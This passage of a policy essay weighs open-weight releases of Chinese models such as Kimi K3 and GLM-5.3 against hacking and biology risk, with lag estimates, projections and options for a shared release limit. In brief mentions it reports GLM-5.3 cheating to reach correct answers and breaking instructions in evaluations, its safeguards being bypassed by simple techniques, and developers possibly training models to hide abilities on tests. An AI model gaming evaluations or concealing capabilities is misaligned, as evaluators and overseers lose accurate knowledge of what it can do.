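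The rule for inconclusive results may matter as much as the limit itself. In the invented example, a model has a test result of 55 but might later reach 66. Özcan and colleagues would keep its weights private because they make openness depend on demonstrated safety. The AI Frontiers essay calls for strong evidence of danger, which would probably allow the developer to publish the weights.

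## What happens when a Chinese open model reaches the dangerous level

The plan to lead in open models below a dangerous level works only while the best Chinese open model also stays below that level. In July 2026, Kimi K3 looked like the model most likely to reach that level because it ranked close to the best closed models overall, but it turned out to be much weaker at hacking. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced four weeks later, came much closer to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided in April was too dangerous for general release.

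### Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 16 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. It published them that day, under a licence that lets people modify and fine-tune the model, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It was the largest open-weight language model available at its launch, according to Fortune (2026), ahead of DeepSeek V4 with 1.6 trillion. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), roughly the combined memory of 20 Nvidia H100 processors, so an attacker would have to own or rent a small cluster to run the full model.

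K3 was close to the frontier in general ability. Nathan Lambert reported in Interconnects that it ranked second on the overall index from Vals AI, a testing company. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat it on the index from Artificial Analysis, another tester. Demand was so high that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions.

Its hacking scores were much lower. In joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, somewhat above GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already finished it, the best of them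 in six or seven out of ten attempts.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 handled long attacks better than earlier open models. On a set of challenges where GLM-5.2 had solved nothing, K3 kept track of what it had already broken into and recovered when an approach failed. On a harder set called FrontierCyber, K3 made progress but produced no verified solution.

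Public evidence about K3's biology abilities is more limited, because the two governments tested only its hacking. Reflection AI's comparison of open models and its small trial with novices give some reason for concern, but they don't show whether K3 reaches OpenAI's High level.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and at first gave access only to selected partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights. By early September, anyone could download the model.

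Among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat GLM-5.3, according to Axios. GLM-5.3 beat both on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai achieved this by training its existing model further. A company can therefore bring an open model much closer to the frontier in one dangerous skill within about two months. General rankings would have given little warning, since K3 ranked near the top but was far behind at writing exploits.

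Anthropic's researchers concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude's.

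Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so it gains from this comparison. But Fasano and colleagues also cite CAISI, which doesn't sell models and rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. Irregular's results were more mixed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed some multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations. Testers therefore have to check that a high score reflects skill and not a shortcut.

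Whether GLM-5.3 crossed the dangerous level depends on who defines it. The model is probably past OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity, since GLM-5.2 was already near it on some skills, but no published test appears to put it at Critical. It roughly equals Mythos Preview at building exploits. An American company with a fixed limit at High can therefore no longer match the best Chinese open model at hacking, though it might still lead in other skills.

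### Why estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many hacking tests into one index. Barry uses that index to compare GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Other estimates of the lag are as low as three months.

| Source | What it compares with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
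| Interconnects | Kimi K3's general ability | 3 to 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2's general ability | About 6 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 at building exploits, against Mythos Preview | About 5 months, from April to early September |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on a combined hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

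Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different skills, as AISI's two results for GLM-5.2 show. GLM-5.3 may be strong at exploits and weaker at other parts of hacking, which would explain why Anthropic's researchers judged it comparable to a model from April while Barry judged it comparable to models from early 2026. AISI also says it probably underestimated open models slightly because it did not tune its test setup for them.

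The length of the lag also depends on which dates are used. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected organisations. The lag would be shorter if it started when the public got access, and longer if it started when the company first had the model internally. The end date also depends on which release is counted, because Moonshot and Z.ai both offered their models on their own servers before publishing the weights.

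A short lag in months can hide a large difference in ability. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, it matched closed models that were four months old, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. Although the lag doesn't measure how much more dangerous the best closed model is, it does show how long defenders have had to prepare for the open model's abilities.

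### Projecting the next crossing

Adding these lags to the dates of Mythos Preview (April 2026) and Astra (September 2026) gives a rough projection of when open models will match them.

| Assumed lag | Open model equal to Mythos Preview | Open model equal to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 months | July to September 2026 | December 2026 to February 2027 |
| 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 | January to April 2027 |
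| 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 | March to April 2027 |
| 9 months | January 2027 | June 2027 |

If Anthropic's researchers are right about GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model first reached the dangerous level in late August or early September, which fits a lag of about five months. If Barry's index is the better measure, GLM-5.3 was still short of Mythos Preview then. Open models had improved again by November. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) describes a test by Vals in which DeepSeek came only slightly behind a cyber model that OpenAI offers to a limited group. Nine months therefore looks like too long an estimate of the lag behind Mythos Preview, at least in some hacking skills.

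The projection for Astra is harder to check. No open model appears to have matched it by early December, but one would have done so by then only if the lag were three months or less.

These dates depend on open models catching up with new abilities as fast as they caught up with older ones. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A shortage of chips could slow them. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argued that China lacked the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. Moonshot unveiled K3 less than a month later, which weakens his argument, but chips may matter more if each new generation needs far more computing power.

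The projection also assumes that a model matching Astra's test scores is as dangerous as Astra, but a model could do well on tests without being able to carry out the attacks in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

Finally, the dates depend on Chinese companies publishing whatever they can build. That became less certain on October 24, when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by November 4. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data while trying to keep general coding skills. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, so it failed twice as often. Even so, K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than the previous model.

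### What the United States can do after a crossing

American developers and officials can respond in several ways once a dangerous Chinese model is free to download, but only better defences limit what attackers can do with the copies they already have.

| Response | Effect on attackers who have the Chinese weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an American equivalent | Small, unless the American model is easier to run or adapt | The American release threshold rises |
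| Keep to the old limit | None, but they do not get another dangerous model | Chinese models keep the lead and probably gain users |
| Restrict Chinese models in the United States | They keep their copies but may find it harder to rent servers | American businesses and defenders lose useful tools |
| Strengthen defences | They find fewer targets they can break into | Money, and a great deal of work in a short time |

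If an American company published an equivalent model, businesses would have an alternative to the Chinese one. Attackers would gain little unless the American model could run on cheaper hardware than the small cluster K3 needs. The company would also have given up its old limit, and would face the same choice again when the next Chinese model came out.

A company that keeps to its limit avoids giving attackers a smaller or stronger model than the Chinese one, though it does not protect anyone from the Chinese model itself. Judging by K3.1 Pro, this restraint might put the company at less of a disadvantage than it first appears, because a company can give up the lead in hacking and still try to lead in ordinary programming. Its chances depend on how much coding ability the filtering removes, which Moonshot's hacking scores do not measure.

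Restrictions on Chinese models would mainly affect people who obey them, which is one of Lambert's objections to a ban. A ban on American hosting might inconvenience criminals who need to rent a cluster to run K3, although they could rent one in another country. It would hinder criminals less if they used a smaller model. It would also stop a company in Hugging Face's position from using GLM to investigate an attack.

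Better defences help against every attacker, whichever model they use, but defenders have to finish in time. Let *r* be the time before defenders get access to a new closed model, *p* the time they need to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes, and *L* the open-weight lag. They are ready before the open model arrives only if

*r* + *p* ≤ *L*.

If defenders get access after one month and need six months for the work, they need a lag of at least seven months. With a lag of five months, attackers have two months to exploit unfixed flaws. A closed company can reduce *r* to zero by letting defenders use its model first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues, but finding flaws is only the first part of *p*.

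Axios points out that researchers can find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, which often cost more and are harder to get. Defenders therefore don't always have to wait for the newest model, but some attackers could also find those bugs before an open model catches up.

Defence still helps after a Chinese open model reaches the dangerous level. While closed models stay ahead, defenders can use them to find flaws that the current open model would miss but the next one might find. In biology, preparation time *p* could be several years, much longer than any plausible lag between closed and open models, so early preparation cannot replace a limit.

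### Waiting for a first limited harm

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he thinks campaigners should not use their political influence to seek a ban on open models before the models cause serious harm. He predicts that open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run, but he thinks their supporters are too strong and too convinced of their cause for an early campaign to succeed. He argues that people resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then demand drastic action after the first sign of one. So he would push for early action only when waiting for that sign would be too late.

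He thinks hostile superintelligence is such a case, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, but criminal hacking is not. He expects that open models might enable attacks that cost billions of dollars, and that governments would then panic and ban the models long before the internet collapsed. If defenders can cope, the world will have kept the benefits of open weights, which he values highly because he thinks only an open model can truly belong to its user.

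Alexander finds bioterrorism more frightening but applies the same reasoning. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person might then kill two, and governments would act.

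He gives the strongest counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that there might be no attempted attack between the time AI doubles bioterrorism's effectiveness and the time it multiplies it by a thousand. The world would then get no warning from a smaller attack before a catastrophe.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose serious attempts happen independently at an average rate of *λ* per year, and AI takes *t* years to get from the lower level to the higher one. The chance of no attempt in that time is

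*P* = e^(−*λt*).

With one attempt every two years and an interval of one year, the chance of no warning is about 61 percent. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If attempts became four times as common, the chance would fall to about 14 percent. That is much lower, but still a high risk to accept when the next attack could kill millions. An attempt also serves as a warning only if investigators discover that AI helped.

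He also replies that hacking alone will alarm people enough. That may be true, but there is little sign of it yet. According to Blanco, Lambert pointed out on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after anyone could download it. Lambert takes this as evidence against banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is only somewhat reassuring, because a month is short and the developer has no record of what a model does when a criminal runs it privately.

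Alexander's argument also depends on what a late ban could achieve. It might stop the next release, but the model that caused the harm would remain in circulation, along with any others that companies had published in the meantime. In cybersecurity, defenders can fix the flaws that such a model exploits. If a published model can help make a pandemic weapon, governments may face that danger for years. Waiting for harm before imposing a ban is therefore a much better policy for hacking than for biology.

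### Whether Beijing will keep releases open

Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI in July, the week Moonshot unveiled K3. Lambert knew of no earlier public comment on the subject by a senior Chinese leader. That weekend Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models closed, announced that it would publish the weights of a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters. But Lambert argues in Interconnects that Chinese labs first published weights to get users, attention and feedback. A company that no longer needs help finding customers may stop publishing its best models, even if Xi wants it to continue.

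Chinese policy on hacking tools has since become more cautious. In October the government proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne. The draft cites risks to critical infrastructure and to defence and government systems. How much it affects open models will depend on whether regulators count a general model that can find vulnerabilities as such a tool, and whether they treat publishing its weights as an export.

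Beijing could also restrict foreign access to the best Chinese models more directly. For this to work, Chinese companies would have to keep those models closed, because weights that people in China can download will soon reach other countries. American developers could then lead in open models without exceeding their own limits, and the pressure to raise those limits would mostly disappear.

China is also preparing broader safety rules. Its economic planning agency promised on November 3 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), published the same month in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that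 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

Lambert inferred in July that the Chinese government saw no meaningful risk in current models. That inference looks weaker now, but the essay's warning is about losing control of AI, which is a different danger from criminals downloading it. A safety standard could also require tests before release without forbidding any release. In the near term, Chinese companies will most likely keep publishing strong general models but delay some or remove some hacking ability first.

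### Whether a shared limit could work

An agreement not to publish the weights of models above a certain capability level would require less of both governments than most arms control agreements do. Each could keep building hacking models for its own use, as long as it kept them away from everyone else, including criminals who attack both countries. Violations would be easy to detect because anyone can download a published model and test it. Government testers in the United States, Britain and Japan have already evaluated Chinese open models.

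Copies of a model will be everywhere by the time anyone detects a violation, so the agreement would have to require tests before release. K3 is a modest precedent. The British and American testers published their results four days before Moonshot released the weights, although Moonshot did not need their approval. Testers would also need the weights to find out how dangerous fine-tuning could make a model, and a Chinese company may not want to give its best unpublished model to a foreign government. Each country could test its own models by a common method, but then each would have to trust the other's results.

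The two governments would also have to agree on a measure, and even American researchers disagree about GLM-5.3. A limit based on an observable result would leave less room for argument than one based on a general description of harm. For example, it could forbid publishing any model that runs code of its own choosing on more than a few ExploitBench tasks, which K3 never did. If the test were public, developers could train their models to hide their abilities on it, or avoid training the skills it measures. A secret test would be harder to cheat, but a government that shared one would give its rival examples of how to attack hardened software.

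The two sides might also disagree about whether the limit should be fixed. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This rule is relative, and it is looser than Lambert's buffer because it seems to let an open model equal the best closed one. If the best closed model scored 90 on the invented danger scale, Moonshot could publish one that also scored 90, far above a fixed limit of 60. Chinese negotiators might prefer such a rule because it would let their companies follow American progress, but American negotiators would have good reason to refuse it.

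Biology is probably the best place to start an agreement, because a pandemic would threaten both countries and developers can filter the training data without losing many customers. In cybersecurity, an agreement at OpenAI's High level would come too late for GLM-5.3. An agreement at the Critical level could still work, but the projection suggests that an open model may reach Astra's abilities by June 2027 at the latest. The two governments have not yet agreed on a test, so they would have to move very quickly to prevent that.
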